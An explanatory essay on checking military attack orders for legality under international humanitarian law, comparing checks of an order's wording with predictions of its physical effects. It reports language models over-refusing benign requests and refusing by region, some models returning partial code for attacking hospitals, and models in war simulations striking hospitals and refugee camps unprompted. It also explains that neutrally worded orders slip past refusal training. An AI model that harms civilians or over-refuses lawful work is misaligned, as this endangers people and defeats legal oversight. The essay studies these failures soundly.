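# Checking the physical effects of a military action versus the wording of its request

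## Orders to attack, the law that governs them and two ways to check them

An order to attack is a commander's instruction to use force against a particular person, object or place. International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, limits what such an order may demand. A legality check, made by software or a person, tests whether an attack under the order would break that law. Commanders, legal advisers and the soldiers who receive orders have long made these checks, and software is now used closely enough in attack decisions that it could make them too. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, describes AI decision support as fully integrated into current wars, where staffs use it to plan attacks, pick targets and assess results. Software can check an order in two ways. A wording check judges the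 text of the order and the reasons given for it. An effects check predicts the physical harm the attack would cause and judges that harm.

In an invented example, a two-storey building with a clinic on the ground floor stands beside the market of a contested town. An officer wants to destroy it with a 250-kilogram guided bomb at two in the morning. The officer could word the request as "hit the clinic" or "neutralise the command node at these coordinates", but the grid reference, bomb and hour would be the same.

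A wording check examines the text of the request. It will probably block the blunt version, because a clinic is a protected place. It will probably pass the other version, because a command node is a lawful target and "neutralise" is ordinary staff vocabulary. An effects check uses the grid reference, the bomb and the time of the strike. It looks up what stands at that point and who is likely to be inside at two in the morning, predicts how far blast and fragments will reach, and estimates the casualties at, say, eleven patients and staff. The estimate is the same for both versions because the inputs are the same. The main attraction of judging effects is this invariance to rephrasing, which means that the verdict stays the same when only the words of the request change.

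The effects check can still be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the clinic closed a month ago, enemy officers now direct artillery from the building, and the unit still calls it "the clinic" out of habit. The blunt order may then be lawful, and the figure of eleven is wrong because it comes from an old record. Or suppose the clinic is open and there really is a command post upstairs. The figure is then correct, but it doesn't account for the command post's military value or whether anyone warned the clinic, and the legal answer depends on both.

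### What an order contains and what a check is for

The parts of an attack order that matter here are the target, the place, the weapon, the time and the reason. The place is usually a set of coordinates or an aimpoint on a building. The order may also specify the weapon's fuze setting and direction of approach. The reason is the military advantage, meaning the concrete gain the commander expects from the attack. Much of an effects check requires only the place, weapon and time, which are physical details. The description of the target and the reason for striking it are claims made by someone who wants the attack to go ahead.

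A legality check is meant to stop unlawful attacks before launch and let lawful ones through. It can fail by passing an unlawful attack (a missed violation) or by stopping a lawful one (a false block). Missed violations harm civilians. False blocks can get the attacker's own troops killed, and a check that produces many false blocks gives its users a reason to bypass it.

No check relieves the people who use it of their legal duty. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, stress that commanders stay responsible for verifying targets and weighing civilian harm, whatever technology they use. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI likewise states that the same rules apply to any use of force, with or without AI.

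### The duty to disobey, and how little it covers

The law relied on people who receive orders to refuse the worst ones long before anyone proposed software for the task. Under Article 33 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, the treaty that founded the court (ICC), a subordinate who commits a crime under orders can use the order as a defence only if three conditions all hold: the subordinate was legally obliged to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. This rule does not extend to war crimes, and an unlawful bombing of a clinic would usually be a war crime. So for most orders to attack, a court has to decide case by case whether the illegality was manifest.

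Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, argues that a superior's order can never justify a crime. At most it excuses the person who obeyed, on grounds such as mistake or duress, and the act remains unlawful. A legality check tests the attack, which can be unlawful even if a court would convict nobody who carried it out.

Article 33 governs punishment, while the duty to refuse comes from customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice even without a treaty. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), the legal scholars Grimal and Pollard rely on the ICRC's study of customary rules, which says that "every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order". They also found that states set different standards for refusal. US and British doctrine tells soldiers to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful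 ones, but gives no further test. Canadian doctrine defines manifest illegality as whatever would shock the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person. German doctrine goes further and tells soldiers not to carry out an order that violates human dignity or is of no use for service. Anyone who wants software to refuse orders has to choose one of these standards or write another.

The former army lawyer Maurer (2026) explains in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* that the US Manual for Courts-Martial lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and that subordinates disobey at their own peril. The only exception is a patently illegal order, such as one that directs a crime, and most doubtful orders fall well short of that. Soldiers who obeyed an unlawful order can plead it as a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or "a person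 of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. US military law does not precisely define an unlawful order.

Maurer's main example is the US strikes in 2025, at least 35 in all, on boats that the government said were carrying drugs. In November 2025 CNN and the Washington Post reported that the Secretary of Defense had ordered forces to "kill them all" in the first strike, which left two survivors in the water. If the report is accurate, Maurer argues, this was an order to give no quarter, and the admiral who received it should have disobeyed. Most of the experts who commented thought the boat strikes themselves were illegal too. But the order to carry them out had the features the Manual lists: it reached the drone operator through the proper chain of command, related to a military mission and infringed none of the operator's own rights. An ordinary operator could not tell from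 the order whether the strikes exceeded presidential power or broke a treaty.

Courts have done little to clarify the standard. The ICC first addressed the defence of superior orders in its Al Hassan case. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, a series from the law-of-war centre at West Point, notes that the judges reached the defence on page 815 of an 822-page judgment. Maurer quotes the legal scholar Mark Osiel, who observes that prosecutors tend to bring only the easiest cases, the obvious atrocities.

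Under Osiel's account of manifest illegality, which Maurer adopts, an order is manifestly unlawful when it is criminal whatever the tactical circumstances, so the recipient can recognise it without judging the situation. A wording check can catch such orders if the commander states the crime. The unlawfulness of most other orders depends on tactical circumstances, such as what the building is, who is in it and how large the bomb is. Software that copied only the soldier's duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders would therefore pass every attack whose illegality lies in facts that the order leaves out. A useful legality check has to apply the underlying rules of attack.

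### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Those rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but Grimal and Pollard note that the ICRC regards proportionality and the duty to take precautions as customary law, and therefore as binding on every state.

Distinction, set out in Article 48 and developed in Articles 51 and 52, is the rule that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". ("Purpose" here means the enemy's intended use of the object, not the attacker's aim.) If there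 is doubt whether a house, school or place of worship is serving the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt is likewise presumed to be a civilian. Civilians lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

Articles 12 and 13 give clinics extra protection. A civilian medical unit loses it only if someone uses the unit, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, has been ignored. Having armed guards, treating wounded soldiers or holding rifles taken from them does not count as a harmful act. Even if the clinic in the invented case really were a "command node", it would keep its protection until it had been warned and had ignored the warning.

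Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack "which may be expected to cause" incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The article gives no ratio, and Yoram Dinstein, a leading authority whom Grimal and Pollard cite, holds that nobody can compare military advantage and civilian casualties quantitatively. An estimate of eleven casualties must therefore be weighed against the advantage expected from the particular attack, and eleven may be excessive for a radio relay but not for the headquarters of an army.

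Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must drop a plan if the expected harm is excessive. Anyone in a position to do so must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker should give effective advance warning to civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least, though the United States does not accept this last rule as customary. The usual definition of "feasible", from a separate treaty on mines and booby traps, is practicable or practically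 possible in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military.

All three rules depend on the information available before the attack, and the treaty refers to what is "expected" and "anticipated". Suppose a commander has checked carefully and expects no civilian deaths, but thirty people die because families had moved into a cellar that no feasible observation would have revealed. Those deaths do not by themselves make the attack unlawful. A commander who expects forty deaths from an attack on one parked truck acts unlawfully even if the street turns out to be empty. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, writes that the duty to verify a target is not an obligation of result. It does require the attacker to use the most effective means reasonably available, to seek more information in case of doubt, and to gather facts about the surroundings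 as well as the target. If time passes between the decision and the strike, the attacker has to update those facts. Quéguiner regards a bombing raid on mere suspicion as a violation in itself.

This suits an effects check rather well, because proportionality calls for a prediction made in good faith on the best available data. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, that does not show that the verdict was wrong in law, but a careless prediction is a legal problem even when it comes true.

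Designers must also choose whether the check applies the criminal rule or the broader treaty rule. Under Article 8 of the Rome Statute, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launches it intentionally, knowing that it will cause harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Additional Protocol I omits "clearly" and "overall", and requires only that the excessive harm "may be expected". Software set to detect war crimes would therefore pass some attacks that IHL forbids.

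### Which evidence decides which rule

Some of the main rules depend on the expected effects of the attack, some on the status of the person or object under attack, and some on the attacker's purpose. One rule concerns the content of the order itself. The table groups the rules this way and shows what each kind of check can contribute. Article numbers refer to Additional Protocol I. *Hors de combat* means out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or shipwreck, and a no-strike list is a database of protected places such as schools and hospitals.

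| Decided by | Rule | Evidence in a wording check | Evidence in an effects check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effects | Proportionality (51, 57) | Partial: the advantage the commander claims | Partial: the expected civilian harm |
| Expected effects | Least harmful feasible weapon and method (57) | Little: the name of the weapon | Good: predictions for the alternatives |
| Expected effects | Least dangerous of several similar targets (57) | Partial: the claim that the advantages are similar | Partial: the expected harm at each target |
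| Effects and status | Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations (56) | Little: the name of the site | Good on the likely release and losses; none on military use of the site |
| Status | Civilians and civilian objects (48, 50–52) | Weak: the label in the order | Weak: whatever maps and observation supply |
| Status | Persons *hors de combat* (41) | Occasional: a mention of wounds or surrender | None without live observation |
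| Status | Medical units (12, 13) | Partial: claims of misuse, a record of a warning | Partial: the location, if the no-strike list is current |
| Purpose | Attacks primarily meant to spread terror (51) | Good if the stated reason is honest | None, or indirect |
| Purpose | Starvation; destroying food or water to deny it to civilians (54) | Good if the stated reason is honest | Partial: the predicted loss of food and water |
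| Purpose | Perfidy: killing, injuring or capturing by feigning protected status (37) | Good if the plan describes the deception | None |
| The order itself | No order that there shall be no survivors (40) | Good: the words are the violation | None |

Proportionality, the rule people most often associate with predicted harm, compares expected casualties with anticipated military advantage. The casualty estimate comes from the physical prediction, and the advantage comes from the commander's account of why the target matters. A check that has only one of these cannot complete the comparison, although in practice a large enough casualty estimate for a trivial target will show that the attack is disproportionate.

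Both checks are weakest on the rows about status. A bomb has the same predicted effect on a soldier who is firing and on one who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, but the law allows an attack only on the first. Checking the order's wording is hardly better, because the order will normally use whatever label its author believes or wants others to believe. Deciding these cases requires positive identification and current knowledge of what the person or place is doing. Positive identification is the finding, from observation and analysis, that the thing aimed at is the intended target. An effects check can use this information but does not produce it.

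A wording check provides better evidence of a strike's purpose than a physical check does, and sometimes the only evidence. Two strikes on the same waterworks may have the same predicted physical effects, even if one is meant to cut off a garrison and the other to drive out the townspeople. Lawyers disagree about how much weight purpose should carry. Wording matters most under Article 40, which prohibits *ordering* that there be no survivors. A commander breaches it by giving the order, even if no one has fired yet. The "kill them all" order in the press reports about the boat strikes would fall under this rule, and a model of blast and fragments could not detect it.

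### The argument for a machine that refuses

Grimal and Pollard consider the idea that software might decline an order as well as advise on it. They start from the duty to take precautions, which requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm. If a machine that can do this better is available, they argue, the commander will sometimes have to use it. They allow exceptions, for instance when the force has few such systems and needs them elsewhere. A machine that can make an additional assessment of distinction or proportionality, they add, must also be able to refuse an order, or the assessment has no point.

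They also argue that the threat of court martial, the contempt of comrades and the habits of training discourage a soldier from refusing a doubtful order, and that the soldier can never be sure anyone will support a refusal. Software has no career or comrades to lose. They compare such software to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which overrides a pilot's error. An automatic override depends on accurate readings, and they acknowledge in a note that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019.

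Their proposed design has four stages. The system first authenticates the order. It then assesses distinction, proportionality and precautions in a continuous loop, with a separate component for each. Next, it compares the order with the wider law and with national military manuals, and looks for signs that the order-giver is acting out of revenge or self-preservation. National manuals may tighten treaty rules but not loosen them. The two authors attach this condition with the US torture memoranda of the 2000s in mind. Finally, the system either lets the order proceed or refuses it.

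Their proposal contains both kinds of check without naming them. The second stage requires predicted harm and data about the target, while the search for motive at the third requires the order's text and any other evidence of why someone gave it. One of their examples is entirely a problem of wording. A machine ordered to obtain information "by any means necessary" has to seek clarification or else read the phrase as limited to lawful means. Another example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Grimal and Pollard suggest that their system might have picked up the airliner's identification signal and prevented the launch. The crew believed they were engaging a hostile warplane, so checking the wording of the order to fire would have found nothing wrong.

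The article assumes that future machines will decide well enough to count, on the face of it, as conscious. Many readers will reject that assumption, but the point about precautions doesn't depend on it. Software can meet that point by returning "do not proceed" to a human officer, with reasons. Assaad and Dorsey raise a more practical objection. They report that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality and collateral damage into military AI systems, and they doubt that doing so is technically possible. Their doubt is a strong objection to a machine that judges proportionality by itself, but a weaker one to a machine that predicts the harm and leaves a commander to weigh it against the military advantage, since armed forces already estimate collateral damage by a fixed procedure.

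Grimal and Pollard distinguish three strengths of refusal. In passive refusal, the system informs the order-giver of the problem and allows a similar order. In active refusal, it rejects the order at once but allows similar ones. In preventative refusal, it rejects the order and sets up safeguards against similar ones. In the invented case, the officer whose request to "hit the clinic" was turned down can type "neutralise the command node" a minute later. Under passive or active refusal, a wording check will assess the new sentence separately and may well pass it. Preventative refusal blocks the second request only if the system can recognise it as the same attack, from the grid reference, bomb and hour that the two requests share.

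## Checking how an order is worded and justified

In the clinic case, a wording check can examine the order and the officer's one- or two-sentence explanation of why the building matters. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can process both.

The software picks out the claims in the order and its stated reason: what the target is, how the unit means to attack it, and why. It then matches those claims to rules. The word "clinic" triggers the rules protecting medical units in Articles 12 and 13, so the software looks for a claim that someone has misused the clinic and a record of a warning. "Command node" triggers only the general definition of a military objective, which a command node meets. Finally, the software passes the order, refuses it or returns it with a question, such as whether anyone has warned the clinic.

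Commercial chat models refuse requests without visibly going through these steps. Developers train them on examples of harmful requests until a refusal becomes the likely reply to anything similar. Such a refusal is a learned reaction to text, and legal rules may or may not have influenced it. A designer who wants the rules to affect the verdict has to put them in the model's instructions and require the model to name the applicable ones first.

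### Keyword filters, classifiers and checklists

The simplest alternative to a language model is a fixed filter, which blocks any order containing a word on a list, such as "clinic", "hospital" or "school". Anyone can read the list, the same order always gets the same verdict, and a lawyer can add a word in a minute. But the filter also blocks "evacuate our wounded to the clinic" and "no strikes within 300 metres of the hospital", and it allows an order to attack a maternity ward if that term isn't on the list. A language model can handle synonyms, negation, other languages and most of the context that separates an attack from an evacuation, but its designers can't list in advance everything that will trigger a refusal.

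Moderation classifiers, which attach a label such as "violence" or "self-harm" to a text, are a compromise between checking an order's physical effects and checking its wording. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) points out that these tools mostly use broad categories of harmful content rather than the standards of international law. They are poorly suited to checking attack orders because lawful attacks are also violent.

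The setup of the matching step measurably affects its accuracy. In *WARBENCH*, a benchmark of military decisions, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge the legality of plans for 27 scenarios and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Without a checklist, the models agreed with the experts 71.1% of the time on average and condemned 20.0% of the lawful plans. With checklists drawn up by military lawyers, agreement rose to 88.9% and the share of lawful plans condemned fell to 6.2%. The published percentages fit only if 13 of the 27 plans were lawful, which means the models missed about 37% of the violations without a checklist and about 16% with one. The sample is tiny, but the improvement is large. However, the lawyers' checklist for proportionality compares the expected military advantage with the anticipated civilian harm, and an order seldom states the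 harm.

Models also seldom ask for missing information. When Li and colleagues removed 60% of the sentences from their scenarios, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.52 in tactical quality. The models tended to base the whole decision on whatever was left, such as a comparison of troop numbers, and did not reliably become more cautious or request the missing facts. When reports contradicted each other, they tended to pick one and ignore the conflict. These scores measure tactics, not legality, but a wording check that behaved the same way would approve or refuse orders that it should have sent back. A safer check would have a fixed list of required facts and return any order that lacks one.

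### What only the text can supply

The stated purpose of an attack is the clearest example of evidence found only in the wording of a request. A request to bomb the waterworks "to get the townspeople moving" points to an unlawful aim.

A wording check can also cover the military advantage a request claims. "Command node" names a kind of target without explaining what the attacker gains by destroying it. A commander could weigh a more specific claim, such as "directs the artillery that is shelling our river crossing", against eleven expected casualties. The check can't verify the claim, but it can detect when the claim is missing or when the same stock sentence appears in forty requests in a row, and prompt the requester for a real one.

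Orders and their justifications can also contain admissions. A remark such as "the clinic is still seeing patients" shows what the officer knew, which matters for the war crime of disproportionate attack. An officer who writes that a school is "probably" an arms store has recorded doubt, so Article 52's presumption of civilian status applies.

An admission in an order that the attack is unlawful is a strong reason to stop it, but the absence of one is hardly a reason to let the attack proceed, because most people who give unlawful orders do not describe them that way. People who know that software will screen their requests have another reason to write less.

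### Refusing requests that state the crime

Most of the direct evidence about how language models respond to unlawful military requests comes from tests of refusal. Mavi and colleagues wrote 322 prompts based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law. Each prompt was an open request for help with a violation, such as disguising combatants as civilians or choosing the tactics that would best terrorise a population into submission. The researchers sent each prompt to eight models, with no follow-up messages. Three other language models then voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

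Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 unlawful requests. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99.07%, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 98.76% each, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 95.03%. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 each refused about 93%. Mistral Large refused the fewest, 88.82%, and answered about one in nine. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the ranking is of historical interest. The test's design is more useful because it shows what a high refusal rate can and can't establish.

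A filter that blocked every message would also score 100%, so a tester has to include lawful requests to tell judgement from blanket refusal. According to Mavi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top scorer, answered only 65.53% of benign prompts. Adding an instruction that listed the main legal prohibitions and duties raised the figure to 94.41%.

The same instruction made refusals more informative. Without it, the share of prompts that drew a refusal with some explanation ranged from 7.76% for o3-mini to 80.12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With it, six of the eight models gave such a refusal on at least 86% of prompts. An officer checking whether an order is legal needs the explanation, because a bare "I can't help with that" doesn't identify which fact or rule is the obstacle.

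However, a model's explanation doesn't always rest on the law of war. One prompt asked whether a force could flog prisoners as a deterrent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reply, which the researchers praise, cited the US constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, the UN Convention against Torture and modern prison policy. It reached the right verdict without mentioning the law of war. A model can evidently refuse a war crime because the request sounds cruel, but it may then miss one that is described in neutral terms.

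The test's weak spots support that reading. Models were more likely to give a usable answer when a prompt combined a violation with technical language or a request for computer code. In one case, models objected to a program for attacking hospitals, yet some still returned part of the code. The unlawful aim was as plain as in the other prompts, but the request resembled ordinary programming work.

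### Choosing targets instead of answering requests

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, argues that refusing explicit violations may be poor evidence of how a model will behave in a conflict. Drinkall therefore tests which actions models choose when nobody has asked them for anything unlawful. In each simulation, one model plays six invented nations in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, every nation chooses up to three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the strikes hit military targets, five hit dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five hit civilian targets that the menu names openly, including a refugee camp and a hospital. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

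All three models attacked civilian targets. Llama 3.1 did so in about two-thirds of its simulations (an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation), GPT-4o in about a third (1.50) and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth (0.90). The region made little difference to these figures. Dual-use strikes were far more common, at roughly 15 to 17 per simulation for every model, but the simulation doesn't contain the facts needed to tell how many of them would have been unlawful.

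GPT-4o appears in both studies. It refused nearly 99% of the openly unlawful prompts but bombed something civilian in a third of the simulations. The gap arises partly because one figure counts single prompts and the other counts whole simulations. A simulation holds up to 252 choices, so 1.50 civilian strikes per simulation is about 0.6% of them, which is no worse than the model's failure rate on the prompts. The results do differ in the situation the model faced. The prompts asked for a violation, and the model had only to decline. In the simulations, it had lawful options on every turn and nobody pressed it to attack civilians, yet it sometimes chose the hospital or the refugee camp. A model that behaves this way follows a rule when refusing requests but does not treat it as a limit on its own plans.

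The strikes also became more harmful as the simulations went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty value, averaged from three historical incidents, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The mean value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These values are useful only for comparing models, and the study had no human comparison group. Drinkall also concedes that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since half the actions on it were strikes or other uses of force. Even so, a check that examines orders one at a time would miss a trend like this.

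### Judgement in realistic scenarios

Li and colleagues ran a test closer to the work of a military staff. They built 136 scenarios from engagements since 1945, replaced the names of countries and places with generic labels, and included legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. They tested nine models in January and February 2026. Each model played a commander and drafted a plan. Three language models then applied the lawyers' checklists to the plan and decided by majority vote whether it complied with the law.

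| Model | Scenarios refused (%) | Compliant decisions (%) | Legal constraints identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1 | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4 | 88.5 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4 | 82.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9 | 79.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1 | 75.6 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7 | 38.5 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5 | 35.0 | 28.7 |
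| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 31.0 | 25.4 |

The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models tested, so each helped score its own answers. That may have raised their scores by a few points, but it can't explain the drop to below 40% among the small models, the ones that would fit on a laptop in the field.

Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate targeting of civilians 19%, restricted weapons 11% and other violations the remaining 5%. The large commercial models mostly misjudged proportionality when several aims competed. The small ones often authorised strikes on hospitals with no sign that they had identified hospitals as protected. Models that identified more of the relevant constraints also complied more often, from which Li and colleagues infer that most violations come from overlooking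 a rule rather than deliberately breaking it. Differences in general ability could also explain this correlation. A separate experiment gives the inference some support, because compliance improved by an average of 3.8 percentage points when five of the models reasoned in writing before deciding.

The paper's further conclusion that refusal rates are "completely decoupled" from compliance is too strong. Across the nine models, those that refuse more tend to comply more, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, presumably because developers of the most capable models also invest the most in safety training. The conclusion holds better within the top group, where GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 and still complied less often in the ones it answered.

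The pattern of refusals is more revealing than their number. The three commercial models refused every scenario from the Arab–Israeli conflict. No model refused any of the 13 scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence and humanitarian dilemmas were of the same kind. At their average refusal rates, the nine models together would have produced about seven refusals there. None of the scenarios named a country, so something else in the descriptions must have caused the difference. Li and colleagues attribute it to filters for politically sensitive topics. Drinkall found few regional differences, but that study counted strikes, not refusals. The law of war is the same in both regions, so a legality check would be applying some other standard if its verdicts depended on how controversial a conflict is.

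### Why a neutral description gets through

Models learn to refuse largely from training examples in which the text makes the harm visible. An order in ordinary staff language shows few signs of harm. "Neutralise", "node" and a grid reference appear mostly in lawful contexts, so the model will most likely carry on with the task. Without the word "clinic", which was the cue to refuse, nothing in the text triggers a refusal.

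The first of two separate problems is sensitivity to form, where a model gives different verdicts on texts that contain the same information. Mavi and colleagues review earlier experiments in which changes to grammar, technical vocabulary and language each altered how often models refused. Better training can reduce this sensitivity, and testers can measure it with sets of requests that differ only in phrasing.

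The other problem is missing information, which better training can't fix. Suppose a headquarters issues 100 orders that all read "neutralise the command node at these coordinates", and in five cases the building is a protected site. A check that has only the text must treat all 100 alike, so it either misses five violations or blocks 95 lawful attacks. More generally, when a share *p* of the orders with a given text is unlawful, no check confined to that text can have an error rate below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This limit applies to a very capable model as much as to a keyword list. A check can do better only by obtaining more facts, either by asking the officer or by consulting another source.

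This can happen even when the officer is honest. Military writing is meant to be brief and neutral, and the author of an order may sincerely believe that the building is a command node. Software may soon make the neutral style universal. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a US project that aims to use language models to draft operations plans and orders. A model that writes in standard staff language would, as a matter of style, leave out the words that a wording check looks for.

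### Safeguards in deployed military models

The lawsuits between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon probably provide the most detailed public account of the safeguards on a military language model. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude: training that shapes its behaviour, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept.

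The Pentagon has used a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025, and its safeguards are weaker. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is purely contractual. Anthropic can't enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Before each new version goes into service, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test its responses to realistic prompts. This description includes no check on whether individual attacks are legal, so any refusal of an unlawful order would have to come from the model's training.

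The order also mentions a case of false blocks. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, perhaps because legitimate questions about dangerous diseases resemble the requests that Anthropic trains the model to decline. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon sought a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the signed contract, according to Direct Message News (*The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract*, 2026). Such a target does not distinguish false blocks from correct refusals.

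Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, arguing among other things that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic refused a final demand on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

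Neither side proposed that software judge the legality of an attack. Anthropic's two bans concern kinds of use, and they would have applied even to an autonomous strike that fully complied with IHL. The Pentagon's clause allows only lawful use but lets the Pentagon decide what is lawful. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

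That court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and it struck down one of the two designations. It also accepted as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, which is the most serious form of false block.

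A D.C. Circuit ruling could affect anyone who builds a wording check into a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that a supplier can create a supply chain risk by manipulating a product so that it denies a function, whatever the motive. The lack of a remote off switch did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. On that reading, a supplier that trains a model, without the Pentagon's agreement, to refuse certain orders may be creating the risk that the statute covers, even if the orders are unlawful. Judge Henderson, in dissent, would have limited "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions.

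Anthropic petitioned the appeals court again on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

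## Predicting what a strike will physically do

US forces have for years made the kind of prediction an effects check needs, using a stepwise method called collateral damage estimation (CDE). Collateral damage is unintended harm to people or property that would not be lawful targets. The method is mostly reference tables, measured distances and simple arithmetic, so the designer of an effects check could copy much of it.

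The fullest public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction numbered CJCSI 3160.01B. Its opening pages limit it to military and government readers, but the Pentagon has since posted it on a public website. It is no longer current. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites edition E, dated 31 July 2024, which is not public. The Joint Chiefs' public website for such instructions, the *CJCS Directives Library*, holds only unclassified and unrestricted ones, and the syllabus directs students to a site for military and government users.

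The 2026 course still teaches the five levels of the 2015 edition and still uses radius tables and a casualty worksheet. The overall procedure has probably not changed, although particular numbers and rules may have. Outside the US forces, schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain use the same teaching material.

### Five questions before an attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions, which in plain words are:

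1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as chemical stores within reach of the weapon?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using this one, spare them and still achieve the aim?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

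Someone else identifies the target, and the analyst who makes the estimate only confirms that this has been done. Without that confirmation the process stops. A footnote in the instruction gives a good reason for the rule: according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If the identification is wrong, the method will still predict the effects quite accurately, but for a strike on the wrong target.

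The last question combines a legal judgement, whether the harm is excessive, with an administrative one, whether a higher commander must approve the strike. The first is the proportionality test, and the second depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. The instruction's appendix on casualty estimates repeats the question but leaves out the part about excessive harm. The omission is accurate, because the arithmetic can be used to work out who must make the decision but not what they should decide.

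### The radius and the hazard area

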